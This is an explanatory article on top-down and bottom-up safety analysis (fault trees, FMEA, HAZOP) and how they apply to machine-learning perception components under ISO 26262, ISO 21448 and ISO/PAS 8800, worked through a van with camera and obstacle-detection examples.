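# Fault trees and FMEA for machine-learning systems: top-down and bottom-up safety analysis

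## Top-down and bottom-up safety analysis: how each works

Engineers use safety analysis to find the ways a system could hurt people or damage property before it does. In deductive, or top-down, analysis, they start from an unwanted event, such as a train passing a red signal, and work back to its possible causes. In inductive, or bottom-up, analysis, they start from a possible fault, such as a relay that sticks, and work forward to its possible effects. The best-known deductive method is fault tree analysis (FTA), and the best-known inductive one is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Engineers developed both methods through work on missiles, aircraft and power stations, whose parts are physical and have written specifications. They now also apply them to machine-learning components, which learn their behaviour from data. How well that works depends on the methods' assumptions, which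 are easiest to see in ordinary hardware.

FMEA is older than fault tree analysis, and Ruijters and Stoelinga, in *Fault Tree Analysis*, count it among the earliest systematic techniques for assessing dependability. Kabir, in *An overview of Fault Tree Analysis*, traces its extended form, which also ranks failures by how critical they are, to a US military procedure. He credits fault tree analysis to H. A. Watson of Bell Laboratories, who devised it in 1961 for the Minuteman missile. According to Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, a calculation early in the Apollo programme put the chance of getting astronauts to the Moon and back so low that NASA abandoned numerical risk analysis. It relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until the Challenger accident of 1986 revived its interest in fault trees.

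### Faults, failures, hazards and risks

A fault is a defect or abnormal condition in a part, such as a cracked solder joint. An error is the incorrect internal state that follows when something activates the fault: the camera warms up, the joint opens and a voltage drops to zero. A failure is the loss of the function itself, or its drift outside specified limits, as when the camera stops sending pictures. One part's failure then becomes a fault in the larger system around it, and the chain continues upward. (Standards for AI components extend it in the other direction, back into the data.)

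Some documents use these words differently, so it helps to check which convention applies. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, follows a software vocabulary in which the error comes first, often as a human mistake, and the fault is the resulting defect in the program. Stamatelatos and colleagues use "fault" more broadly still. If a relay closes at the wrong moment because an upstream device sent it a bad signal, they count the closing as a fault even though the relay has not failed.

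A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, and risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. Some failures create no hazard, such as a reversing camera that stops working while the van is parked. A hazard can also exist without a failure, for example when a child is standing just outside the field of view of a working camera.

For machine learning, the most important distinction is between random and systematic failures. A random failure happens at an unpredictable time, usually through wear or physical damage, and engineers can measure its rate by observing many copies of the part. A systematic failure results from a mistake or weakness in the design and recurs whenever the same conditions do. Khlaaf quotes the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262, under which the cause of such a failure "can only be eliminated by a change of the design" or of the documentation and similar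 factors. Replacing a worn-out power supply with a new one of the same model fixes a random failure, but another copy of a faulty program has the same fault. Running two copies side by side gives no protection either, since both will go wrong on the same input.

Dobi, Gleirscher and colleagues (2015), in *Model-based Hazard and Impact Analysis*, make a similar distinction between software and physical faults. They attribute most software faults to wrong requirements or to mistakes in turning requirements into executable code, while physical parts suffer from wear and unforeseen stress. The physics can be complicated, but analysts can at least list the classes of physical fault and model them.

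### From the parts upward: FMEA

For example, a van might have a rear camera that can draw power from either of two supplies, A and B, each able to run the camera alone. The camera sends its picture to a computer that decides whether the van may reverse.

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, set out FMEA in seven steps. The team lists the functions of each part, and then the failure modes, meaning the ways in which each function could go wrong. For every failure mode it works out the effect and scores its severity from 1 to 10, finds the cause and scores how often it is likely to occur, and looks at the existing controls and scores how well they would detect the problem. The product of the three scores is the risk priority number:

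RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

The seventh step is to decide on remedies, starting with the failures that have the highest RPNs. For a high RPN to mean high risk, a 10 on the detection scale has to stand for a failure that the controls would almost certainly miss, although Rismani and colleagues word the scale the other way round. Here are three example rows for the van, with illustrative scores.

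| Part and failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera sends nothing | No image; the computer notices at once | 8 | 2 | 2 | 32 |
| Camera repeats its last frame | The computer acts on an old picture | 9 | 2 | 8 | 144 |
| Supply A gives no output | None while B works; the backup is gone | 3 | 4 | 7 | 84 |

Supply B would get the same row as A. The frozen picture ranks highest, even though it is no more frequent than a dead camera, because nothing in the van would reveal it. To fix this, the camera could number its frames and the computer could check that the numbers advance. That might lower the detection score from 8 to 2 and the RPN from 144 to 36.

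The RPN ranks failure modes but does not measure risk. The scores multiplied to produce it are judgements on a ten-point scale, so an RPN of 144 does not mean 4.5 times the danger of an RPN of 32. A failure that could kill someone, scored at 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, would rank below the loss of a spare power supply, which is a good reason to review severe failure modes whatever their RPN.

An FMEA can also use measured probabilities. Stamatelatos and colleagues analyse two amplifiers in parallel, each with a failure probability of 10⁻³. From experience, 90% of failures leave an amplifier "open", which is harmless as long as the other one works. Another 5% are short circuits, which make the whole system fail, and they conservatively assume that the remaining 5% do too. Each amplifier therefore contributes 10% of 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁴, so the probability that a single amplifier failure makes the system fail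 is 2 × 10⁻⁴. Counting every amplifier failure as a system failure would have given 2 × 10⁻³, ten times as much.

That result is limited to single causes because an FMEA takes one fault at a time and assumes that everything else works. No row covers both amplifiers failing open together. Likewise, the van's table lists no immediate effect for the loss of either supply, and no row covers the loss of both, which blinds the camera. Analysts can extend the table to pairs of faults, which is practical for a handful of parts, but 1,000 failure modes produce 499,500 pairs. Stamatelatos and colleagues also warn that the work can turn into filling out forms.

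### From the unwanted event downward: fault trees

A fault tree starts with the top event, the unwanted event at the root of the tree. The analyst states what happens and when. For the van, the top event could be "no image reaches the computer while the van is reversing". The analyst also sets the boundary of the analysis, which in this case leaves out the computer and the wiring.

The next step is to find only the immediate causes of the top event. Stamatelatos and colleagues call this rule "think small" and illustrate it with a dry tap. The immediate cause is either a blockage in the tap or a lack of water reaching it. The water company could also have shut off the supply, but that cause is further back. The analyst settles the immediate cause before moving one step back along the pipe, because small steps make it harder to skip a cause.

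For the van, no image arrives if the camera has failed (C) *or* has no power. Either is enough, so an OR gate joins these two events to the top event. The camera has no power only if supply A has failed (A) *and* supply B has failed (B), so an AND gate joins those two. The tree stops at the three basic events C, A and B. An analyst could go on to capacitors and solder joints, but analysts usually stop at the level where good failure data exist, provided that the events at that level are independent.

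A third kind of gate, the K-of-M gate, handles partial redundancy. It has M inputs and passes the failure upward when at least K of them have occurred. If a van had three cameras and needed any two, a 2-of-3 gate would describe the loss of vision. K counts failures, not working units. A system that needs three working units out of four fails at the second loss, so its gate is 2-of-4. An OR gate is a 1-of-M gate, and an AND gate is an M-of-M gate.

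A **cut set** is any combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any one event would leave the rest insufficient. The van has two minimal cut sets, {C} and {A, B}. The combination {C, A} is also a cut set, but it is not minimal because C alone is enough. A minimal cut set with only one member identifies a single point of failure, which here is the camera (C).

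The cut sets are easy to see in a tree this small. For larger trees, Kabir describes a procedure called MOCUS. The analyst starts with the top event in a table and replaces each gate with its inputs. The inputs of an AND gate go side by side in one row, while each input of an OR gate gets its own row. When only basic events remain, the analyst deletes repeated events within each row, then deletes any row that contains all the events in another row.

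Suppose both of the van's power supplies run through one fuse, F. Power is then lost if (A or F) and (B or F). Expanding the gates gives four rows: {A, B}, {A, F}, {F, B} and {F, F}. The last reduces to {F}, which makes the two middle rows redundant because they also contain F. That leaves {F} and {A, B}. The design appeared to have a backup for everything except the camera, but the fuse is a second single point of failure.

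**Probabilities.** Two rules carry numbers up the tree. For an AND gate,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A),

where P(B | A) is the probability that B fails given that A has failed. For an OR gate,

P(C or D) = P(C) + P(D) − P(C and D).

Suppose the camera in the van without the fuse fails with probability 10⁻⁴, and each supply with probability 10⁻³, over some fixed period. If the supplies fail independently, P(B | A) equals P(B), and the chance of losing both is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. The top event then has probability 10⁻⁴ + 10⁻⁶ − 10⁻¹⁰, or about 1.01 × 10⁻⁴.

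The camera accounts for 99% of that figure, so better power supplies would barely reduce it, whereas a second, independent camera would bring the total down to about 10⁻⁶. With only one supply, the total would be about 1.1 × 10⁻³, so the backup supply cuts it by a factor of about eleven. That whole gain depends on the two supplies failing independently. If whatever stops supply A always stops supply B as well, then P(B | A) = 1 and the total returns to 1.1 × 10⁻³.

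The subtracted term was too small to matter. Analysts often drop such terms and add up the probabilities of the minimal cut sets. This "rare-event approximation" can only overestimate the probability of failure. Ruijters and Stoelinga give the example of a 2-of-3 gate over memory units that each fail with probability 0.1. The probabilities of its three failing pairs add up to 0.03, while the true value is 0.028. The approximation gets worse as failures become more common. For example, the probabilities of ten independent cut sets at 0.1 each add up to 1, but the true value is 0.65.

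*Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) works through a larger case, an industrial safety function with three sensors, a logic unit, a relay and two valves. The function has seven minimal cut sets, each a pair of failures. The probability that it is unavailable is about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵. Failure of both valves accounts for about 95% of that, so an engineer with money for only one improvement would spend it on the valves.

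The inputs to such a calculation come from observed failure rates. If a part can fail without anyone noticing, the probability that it is out of order at any given moment also depends on how long the fault stays hidden. When this probability is small, it is roughly the failure rate multiplied by half the time between tests. Jahanian's sensors fail at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour and are tested every four years, which gives about 8.8 × 10⁻⁴. The 10⁻³ for each of the van's supplies would fit a failure rate of 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour and a yearly test. Testing twice a year would halve that probability.

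### What the analyst must already know

An FMEA must start with a list of parts and the ways each can fail. It does not require a list of accidents, because the analysis identifies the effects of each failure. A fault tree must start with an unwanted event that someone has already identified, and it requires enough knowledge of the design to trace that event's causes.

In the van example, each requirement caused its method to miss a failure. The frozen picture had the highest RPN in the table but is correctly absent from the fault tree, because the top event was "no image" and a frozen camera still delivers an image. It would need its own tree, with a top event such as "the computer acts on an outdated image". The table missed the loss of both supplies, which the tree showed. Stamatelatos and colleagues conclude that a full set of accident sequences generally takes both approaches, the deductive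 one to keep attention on the event that matters and the inductive one to keep the search broad.

Stamatelatos and colleagues call it bad practice to build a fault tree by joining FMEA rows that end in the same effect. The rows do not record how causes combine, and they may not include all the causes the top event requires. They are useful for checking a finished tree, since any row whose effect is the top event should appear in it as a cut set with one member.

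Both methods depend on people thinking of what could go wrong, and a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) helps them do that. The team combines each guide word on a list with a quantity that matters to the system. Ruijters and Stoelinga give "insufficient", "no" and "incorrect" as typical guide words and coolant as a typical quantity, and note that the chemical industry still uses the method. For the van's picture, "no" gives the missing image, "late" gives the frozen one, and "part of" suggests an image with one side obscured by mud, which neither the table nor the tree has covered so far. The team can trace each deviation upward as a failure mode or downward as a top event.

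### A component that learns from examples

Suppose the van's computer now runs a program that reports whether each picture contains a person. Nobody knows how to write rules for recognising a person from the brightness of a million pixels, so engineers use supervised learning. They collect many pictures and have people label each one "person" or "no person". The model is a mathematical function that takes in a picture and returns a score for "person". It often has millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters.

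At the start the parameters are arbitrary and so are the scores. Training consists of adjusting them. A loss function measures how far each score lies from the correct label, and the aim is to make the average loss over the n training examples small:

average loss = (1/n) × Σ loss(model(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where xᵢ is the i-th picture and yᵢ its label. An algorithm calculates how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, shifts all of them a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many thousands of times.

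A model could reach a low training loss by memorising its examples, which would not help it on the road. Engineers want it to generalise, that is, to perform well on pictures it has never seen. To estimate how well it does this, they set some labelled pictures aside before training and use them only for testing. If the model gets 1% of 10,000 test pictures wrong, its error rate on further pictures of the same kind is probably between 0.8% and 1.2%.

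"Of the same kind" is a strong condition, because the test score is an average over whatever mix of pictures the engineers collected. If only 50 of the 10,000 show a person at night, the model could miss every one of those people and still score 99.5%. If the collection contains no night pictures, the score gives no direct evidence of how well the model detects people at night.

The power supply's data sheet gives the voltage it should deliver and the permitted deviation, from which an analyst can derive the failure modes: no voltage, too little, or too much. The person detector may have a requirement such as "detect every person within ten metres", but no document describes how the model should get from pixels to an answer. The training examples take the place of that part of the specification, and they cover only the cases that someone collected and labelled. When the model misses a person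 in a dark coat, there is no worn part to replace and usually no faulty line of code to correct. An unchanged model will normally miss the same person again when given the same picture, so the failure is systematic. Partly for this reason, Khlaaf argues that techniques designed around random hardware failures do not suit AI systems.

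## From a gap in the data to a hazard: the chain of causes

A learned component can cause harm even when nothing in it has broken. The cause is then a functional insufficiency, a limit in the component's specification or performance. This often results from a data shortfall, a deficiency in the training or test data such as missing conditions, wrong labels or an unrepresentative mix of examples.

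For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles* (2024), extends both standards to AI and proposes a causal model of where functional insufficiencies come from.

### A missing animal, link by link

UL Solutions' *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) illustrates the causal model with a training set that lacks one class of animal. Suppose the animal is a deer, and the van now also has a forward camera, a model that detects obstacles in the camera's images, and a program that brakes when the model detects one.

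The chain starts with the specification. The team left deer off the list of objects that the training pictures had to contain, so nobody collected pictures of them. Mistakes in later steps could have had a similar result. The camera crews might have driven only in cities, or the labellers might have had no "deer" category and left the animals unmarked. Unmarked deer are arguably worse than no deer, because they train the model to treat deer as background.

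Such omissions are hard to avoid. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) points out that a training set is always incomplete, and *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* (2025) reports that engineers still have no settled way to specify training data. A requirement such as "detect a pedestrian in the road" also leaves much open, as Burton shows in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022). The team still has to decide what counts as a pedestrian, how distant or hidden a pedestrian the model must be able to detect, and how many misses in a row the vehicle can tolerate.

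The next link is an insufficiency in the trained model, which gives deer a low score. This is likely but not certain, since a model trained on cows and horses might detect deer too. Even if the model misses deer, the van can drive around a city for years without showing the problem.

The insufficiency has an effect only when a triggering condition, here a deer on the road, activates it. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) includes in the triggering condition both the missed object and whatever makes it hard to detect, such as bad weather or an unusual appearance. The model might detect a deer in full sun but miss one at dusk, half hidden by a hedge.

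The model then produces a wrong output, in this case "no obstacle". The error passes to the program that tracks objects from one picture to the next, and then to the program that plans the van's speed. The chain can still break at this point if, for example, a radar detects something solid ahead. Otherwise the van does not brake, which is the hazardous behaviour. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on how close the deer is and whether the driver reacts.

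Some illustrative numbers show how the links combine:

collisions per km = deer encounters per km × P(model misses the deer) × P(nothing else in the van compensates) × P(driver fails to avoid it)

Suppose the van meets a deer every 20,000 km, the model misses half of them, the radar detects 90% of the deer the model misses, and the driver avoids 80% of the remaining collisions. The collision rate per kilometre is then 5 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 5 × 10⁻⁷, or one collision in two million kilometres. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example target of at most 10⁻⁶ undesired events per kilometre, which this rate would meet. But each probability is conditional on the link before it. If the radar's software was trained on the same deer-free drives and misses the same animals, the third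 factor rises to 1 and the van has a collision every 200,000 km, five times as often as the target allows.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires

*Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) quotes clause 6.7.1's definition of the chain. A triggering condition "activates a fault or a functional insufficiency, resulting in an AI error", and an error in one AI component can propagate through the AI system. The chain follows the hardware sequence of fault, error and failure, but adds functional insufficiency as an alternative to the fault.

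Clause 6.7.2 deals with classes of root cause, and clause 6.7.3 classifies errors by their impact on safety. ISO/PAS 8800 covers three broad sources of unwanted behaviour in AI elements: output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. The missed deer is an output insufficiency. A bug in the code that resizes the pictures would be a systematic error, and a memory chip that corrupts one of the model's parameters would be a random hardware error. Engineers handle malfunctions with adapted parts of ISO 26262, and functional insufficiencies with an extension of ISO 21448.

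Two clauses deal with safety analysis. Clause 11.4.3 covers the dataset. Analysts examine the dataset's requirements, design and implementation to find insufficiencies in the data that could affect safety, and they propose countermeasures. In the deer example, they could find the omission in the list of required objects before any driving took place. They could also use a process FMEA to examine each step that produces the data.

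Clause 13 covers the whole AI system. Analysts must identify safety-related faults, functional insufficiencies and AI errors, find their causes, and support measures to prevent or mitigate them. These measures can include changes to the dataset, so a finding about the van's braking can lead to a new requirement that the dataset include more pictures of deer.

The techniques listed for this work include fault tree analysis, FMEA and HAZOP. They also include event tree analysis, which follows the possible sequences after an initial event; Bayesian networks, which represent causes and effects with conditional probabilities; and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which looks for unsafe control actions. None is compulsory. Ansys' *Safety of AI/ML Systems in Road Vehicles* (2026) describes the list as open-ended, and Priyadershi and colleagues note that safety standards set out required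 outcomes "without prescribing methods".

Hazard analysis is outside the scope of ISO/PAS 8800. The engineers responsible for the whole vehicle give the model team the unwanted events and the limits on how often they may occur. Hawkins (2025) gives an example for stop signs in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. The vehicle engineers decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable. They use that figure, the frame rate and the braking distance to derive a requirement that the model correctly detect stop signs in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.

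That breakdown is not always available. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already translated the vehicle's risk limit into targets for the AI component. According to the paper, this assumption does not hold for Level 3 systems, which drive themselves in some conditions and hand control back to a person in others.

The older standards can also lead a team to stop its analysis too early. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues analysed a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, but only within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a system is designed to operate. In their scenario, the perception software places the car on a motorway when it is on a similar road nearby, and the feature switches on. Partly because the driver remains responsible, this hazard received the lowest classification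 under ISO 26262, "quality management", which carries no special safety requirements. Under ISO 21448, the same hazard needed further assessment because injury was possible and drivers could not always control the outcome. The researchers then traced its causes to a learning problem in the model.

### Which properties the data can lack

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) takes nine dataset properties from ISO/PAS 8800. The table gives an example of a shortfall for each.

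| Property | Example of a shortfall |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The boxes drawn around deer are half a metre too wide |
| Completeness | No picture shows a deer at night, although the van will drive at night |
| Correctness | Labellers marked some deer as bushes |
| Independence | Neighbouring frames from one video are in both the training and test sets |
| Integrity | A failed file transfer cut off part of some pictures |
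| Representativeness | One picture in 10,000 shows a deer, against one in 500 on the van's routes |
| Temporality | The pictures predate the electric scooters now on the road |
| Traceability | Nobody knows which camera or drive a picture came from |
| Verifiability | Nobody recorded the time of day, so the share of night pictures is impossible to check |

A project can add its own properties to this list. For example, a project that uses simulated pictures could add fidelity, which is how closely they match real ones.

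These shortfalls enter the chain at different points. Missing or mislabelled deer in the training set can make the model worse. A lack of independence between the training and test sets hides an existing weakness, because the model is tested on pictures very similar to those it was trained on. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues describe research on two driving datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, whose training and test data often covered the same places. When the researchers separated the data by location, measured performance fell significantly. Poor traceability makes the cause of a wrong output harder to find, but does not itself produce one.

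### Burton's causal model

Burton set out a similar chain two years before ISO/PAS 8800 appeared. In his account, limits in the training data or the model's architecture cause insufficiencies in the model, which certain inputs turn into wrong outputs. He gives more attention to the next step, post-processing, which includes plausibility checks, redundant calculations and the rejection of inputs unlike the training data. A safety-related failure happens only when post-processing does not compensate enough for a wrong output and the system takes an unsafe action.

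Burton defines safe behaviour as a contract. For every input i that satisfies a set of assumptions A about the operating conditions, the system's output must satisfy a set of guarantees G:

A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)),

where M(i) is the system's output for input i. Nobody can prove this for every possible picture of a road, so engineers estimate a failure rate λ from a sample:

λ = (inputs that satisfy A but whose outputs break G) / (inputs that satisfy A)

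The system is acceptable if 1 − λ exceeds an agreed minimum. Like the person detector's test score, λ depends on the mix of pictures in the sample. Suppose 10 of 100,000 test pictures show a deer, and the model misses all ten but makes no other mistakes. Then λ is 10⁻⁴, and the system passes if the minimum is 0.999. On forest roads where one picture in 500 shows a deer, the same model fails on 0.2% of pictures, so 1 − λ is 0.998 and the system does not pass.

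Analysts can work through Burton's chain in either direction. In an inductive analysis similar to FMEA, they treat each type of insufficiency as a failure mode. They look for its causes, then check whether design measures suppress those causes and whether operational measures stop the remaining errors from violating a safety goal. They also consider what might weaken those measures, such as a shortage of deer pictures. In a deductive analysis, they start from a specific failure found in validation, such as the van not braking for a deer on a test drive, and work back to its causes.

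### Errors that add up over time

So far the example has treated a missed deer as a single event, but a camera takes many pictures during an approach. Czarnecki and Kuwajima account for this in their SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model (STEAM), which refines the ISO 21448 chain. SOTIF, the subject of ISO 21448, stands for safety of the intended functionality. The model replaces the single error with a sequence of errors, and defines a hazardous error pattern by the size and timing of the errors that lead to hazardous behaviour. It describes vehicle behaviour in a similar way, because a brief lapse in braking may be harmless if the vehicle brakes harder afterwards.

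Suppose the van is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), its camera takes ten pictures a second, and a deer is standing 60 metres ahead. Braking at 5 m/s² takes 40 metres, leaving 20 metres, or ten pictures, in which to detect the deer. One missed picture uses up two metres of that margin. If the model misses more than ten in a row, ordinary braking is no longer enough. Harder braking at 8 m/s² takes only 25 metres and stretches the margin to 17 pictures. (These figures leave out the time the brakes need to respond.)

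Engineers can therefore learn little about the hazard from an average error rate unless they also know how the errors cluster. Suppose a detector meets a requirement like the one in Hawkins's example and misses 5% of frames. If the misses were independent, the chance of ten in a row would be 0.05¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹³. But the same 5% could come from a detector that detects 19 objects out of 20 in every frame and never detects the twentieth. A data shortfall tends to produce the second pattern, because a deer that the model misses in one frame looks much the same in the next.

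STEAM also sorts the conditions of a scenario by whether they affect the system's input and whether they affect the step from hazardous behaviour to harm. Triggering conditions always affect the input. The presence of a deer affects both the input and the outcome. The colour of its coat affects only the camera picture, while an icy road affects the outcome but not necessarily the picture. Analysts judging how severe a failure to brake would be need to consider the deer and the ice but can ignore the coat. They have to include the coat when investigating why the model missed the deer.

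### Where the chain differs from a hardware one

A mechanic can measure the voltage of a failed power supply in the van and replace it. The insufficiency that makes the model miss deer can't be isolated and replaced in this way, because it is spread across parameters that also help detect cyclists and parked cars. Retraining with deer pictures can change any of these parameters. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues cite the principle that "changing anything changes everything", which is a reason to test the retrained model on all the objects it is meant to detect, not only deer.

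A failure rate per hour describes a power supply reasonably well, but whether the model fails depends on what is in front of the camera. A thousand hours of driving in the city don't make the model more likely to fail, yet it may fail in its first hour in a forest. An analyst who includes the model in a fault tree or an FMEA therefore has to state the conditions along with the probability of failure.

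Different shortfalls can produce the same wrong output, so the output alone is not enough to identify the cause. For example, a system could miss a deer and output "no obstacle" because its training set had no deer, had deer labelled as bushes, or had only daytime photos of deer. A dirty lens could also cause this output.

Priyadershi and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they tested a driving model on 1,996 real video clips, altering the pictures with effects such as fog, darkness and blur. They tried SHAP, a popular method that ranks features by their importance to a model's output. In one failure, the real cause was a change in brightness, which SHAP ranked eighth. A separate method, trained to diagnose causes from downstream signals, was right about 30% of the time, no better than always choosing the most common answer. They studied only one driving model, and their alterations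 were triggering conditions, not gaps in the training data. Data shortfalls are a step further back in the chain, so there is little reason to expect them to be easier to identify from the output. Each cause also needs a different remedy, such as collecting new pictures, correcting labels or cleaning a lens, so engineers need tests that separate the possible causes before they choose a remedy.

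## FMEA of components: why it fits hardware and what changes for a trained model

When the van's model misses a deer, an engineer who wants to analyse the miss with FMEA must first decide what counts as a part. The engineer can divide the model into parts, as with a camera, and list the ways each could fail, or treat the whole model as one part and list the ways its output could be wrong. Dividing a system into parts works well for hardware but badly for a neural network, because a part-by-part FMEA relies on four assumptions that mostly don't hold for a network.

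### What a parts FMEA assumes

The input to an FMEA is a design description (*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques*, 2016), which the analyst goes through block by block. The design must therefore separate into blocks, each with a function that someone can state, such as "supply A delivers 12 volts". Without a stated function, nobody could tell whether supply A had failed.

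The second assumption is that each block, like the van's power supplies, can fail in only a few ways. Each failure mode may have dozens of physical causes, but the list of modes is short and complete.

Third, the occurrence score requires a failure rate, or at least a sense of which failures are common. Fourth, the analyst must be able to trace the effects of one fault while everything else works. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) describes the usual route, from the part to the next assembly up, then to the finished product and, where possible, to the customer.

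### A camera as the easy case

*RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020) applies FMEA to a vehicle's front camera. It divides the camera into five components: the lens, the camera body, a grid of colour filters, the image sensor that converts light into electrical charge, and the processor that turns the raw readings into a finished picture. For each failure, it lists the component, the component's input and output, and the effect on the camera's output. For example, a dead pixel is a failure of the image sensor. The sensor still takes in light and puts out raw data, but the picture is altered. Condensation has two entries because it alters the picture when it forms on the lens but can prevent the camera from producing a picture when it forms inside the body.

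The analysis produced 26 named failures, from banding to wind damage, all of which result in an altered image or no image. The first two assumptions therefore hold well, although the components are not perfectly separate. Heat, ice and sand can each affect both the lens and the body, so a single cause can appear in several rows.

The third assumption holds only in principle. A fleet operator could count cracked lenses, but Ceccarelli and Secci left out risk ratings because they found no reference data to support credible ones.

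The fourth holds as far as the camera's output. Whether an altered image, such as one with a scratch across it, leads to a hazard depends on the model that receives it. Ceccarelli and Secci could not work this out from a design description, so they measured it. They wrote software that reproduces the failures in pictures from KITTI, a public collection of driving images, and ran six object detectors on the results, trying 130 configurations of the failures. They also injected failures into the front camera of a simulated self-driving car, to include the effects of repeated decisions. With a power supply, an analyst can usually reason from the fault to the effect using a circuit diagram. Here, they could reason only as far as the picture entering the trained model, and had to find the later effects by experiment.

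### The same assumptions applied to a neural network

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. In a common design, each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results, and passes on the sum if it is positive or zero if it is not. The weights make up most of the parameters that training adjusts. The smallest possible example has one input x, one unit with an incoming weight w, and an outgoing weight v:

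output = v × max(0, w × x)

For any positive x, the output is 6x both when w = 2 and v = 3 and when w = 6 and v = 1. The two networks behave identically for every other input too. So, unlike supply A's voltage, the weight w has no correct value of its own. Only the combination of weights has a function, and a real network combines millions of them.

Layers are easier to identify, since engineers choose how many there are and how they connect. But if a layer's function is described only as turning 512 numbers into another 512, nobody could recognise its failure. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, regard the layers as a generic platform on which training implements the real function. Researchers can sometimes find groups of units with distinct roles inside a trained network, but Salay and colleagues object that this structure emerges during training and that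 retraining on slightly different data can change it arbitrarily. An FMEA based on these groups might need redoing after every retraining.

A weight can fail in only two ways, by being too high or too low. An FMEA of a network with 10 million weights would therefore have 20 million rows, but none of them would describe the missed deer, because every weight has exactly the value that training gave it.

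Running many copies provides no failure rate either, since a thousand copies of the van's model normally give the same score for the same picture. (Engineers can still estimate how often the model errs across many different pictures, which is one reason to speak of a failure probability even for a deterministic model.)

The two-weight network also shows why tracing one fault at a time fails. The effect of changing one weight depends on the other weights and on the input. Doubling w changes the output from 6x to 12x, and halving v changes it to 3x, but doing both leaves it at 6x. If x is negative, none of these changes has any effect, because the unit outputs zero.

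A parts FMEA suits the hardware that stores the network. Radiation can flip a bit in a memory chip, and the effect depends heavily on which bit. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping one bit turns a weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, while flipping another changes it by 0.00000006. These are random failures with measurable rates, and error-correcting memory is a standard remedy. Salay and colleagues also treat a unit that randomly changes its connections during operation as a conventional fault, and note that engineers can test for such faults by deliberately breaking links or altering weights. A parts FMEA therefore helps protect what the network has learned from corruption, but it doesn't check whether the network learned the right thing.

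A network's opacity hinders analysis of its outputs much less than analysis of its internal workings. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* scores how many of the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262 remain usable, giving more weight to those the standard recommends more strongly. If a component has a specification but nobody can interpret its workings, 26% of the verification methods and 97% of the testing methods remain usable. If the component is interpretable but has no specification, about half of each remain usable. An FMEA of outputs should therefore lose little from a network's opacity, but it requires someone to decide what a correct output is.

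### Khlaaf's objection to hardware techniques

In March 2023, Khlaaf raised a broader objection to proposals to apply FMEA and similar techniques to machine-learning models and their datasets. The argument starts from hardware, where engineers know what each part should do and can measure its average time to failure and average repair time. The failures they measure are random, such as a malfunction caused by radiation.

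Software failures are systematic, meaning that they come from problems in the design. Khlaaf gives the example of a race condition, in which two threads of a program wrongly access the same variable at the same time. This may happen once a month and look random, but the cause is in the design. Khlaaf argues that measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible and does little to uncover these design problems.

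The second part of the argument concerns emergent failures, which arise from the way components interact, even when each one works as intended. FMEA looks for defects in components, and Khlaaf notes that safety engineers meant it to be part of a wider assessment of the whole system's behaviour. AI researchers who borrow the FMEA table without that assessment have no way to find emergent failures. Khlaaf extends both parts of the argument to machine learning, where the scale is larger and the behaviour harder to predict, and rejects fault tree analysis for the same reasons.

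Khlaaf instead recommends system-level methods, such as the US military's safety standard MIL-STD-882E, together with an explicit operational design domain. In Khlaaf's view, a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to assess its risks without a defined domain.

The point about failure rates is sound, since no measurement of wear would have revealed that the van's training set had no deer. But it applies to only one source of probabilities. Khlaaf's own example risk assessment gives biased output from a language model a likelihood of between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹. An FMEA also doesn't have to contain rates, as NASA's long reliance on qualitative FMEA showed. The objection about emergence is harder to answer, because better numbers would not help with failures that no single row of the table describes.

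### A wrong output is a wrong output

Six years earlier, Salay and colleagues had taken a more favourable view of FMEA. They concluded that machine learning has faults that ordinary software does not, in the structure of the network, the learning algorithm or the training set. But these faults can only raise the component's error rate, where an error is an incorrect output for some input. Since most software failures also take that form, they saw no reason to analyse the failures of a learned component differently.

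The rest of the van responds only to the model's output. If the model outputs "no obstacle", the van does not brake, whether the cause is a programmer's mistake or a gap in the data. An analyst can therefore trace the effect of a missed deer without understanding the model's weights.

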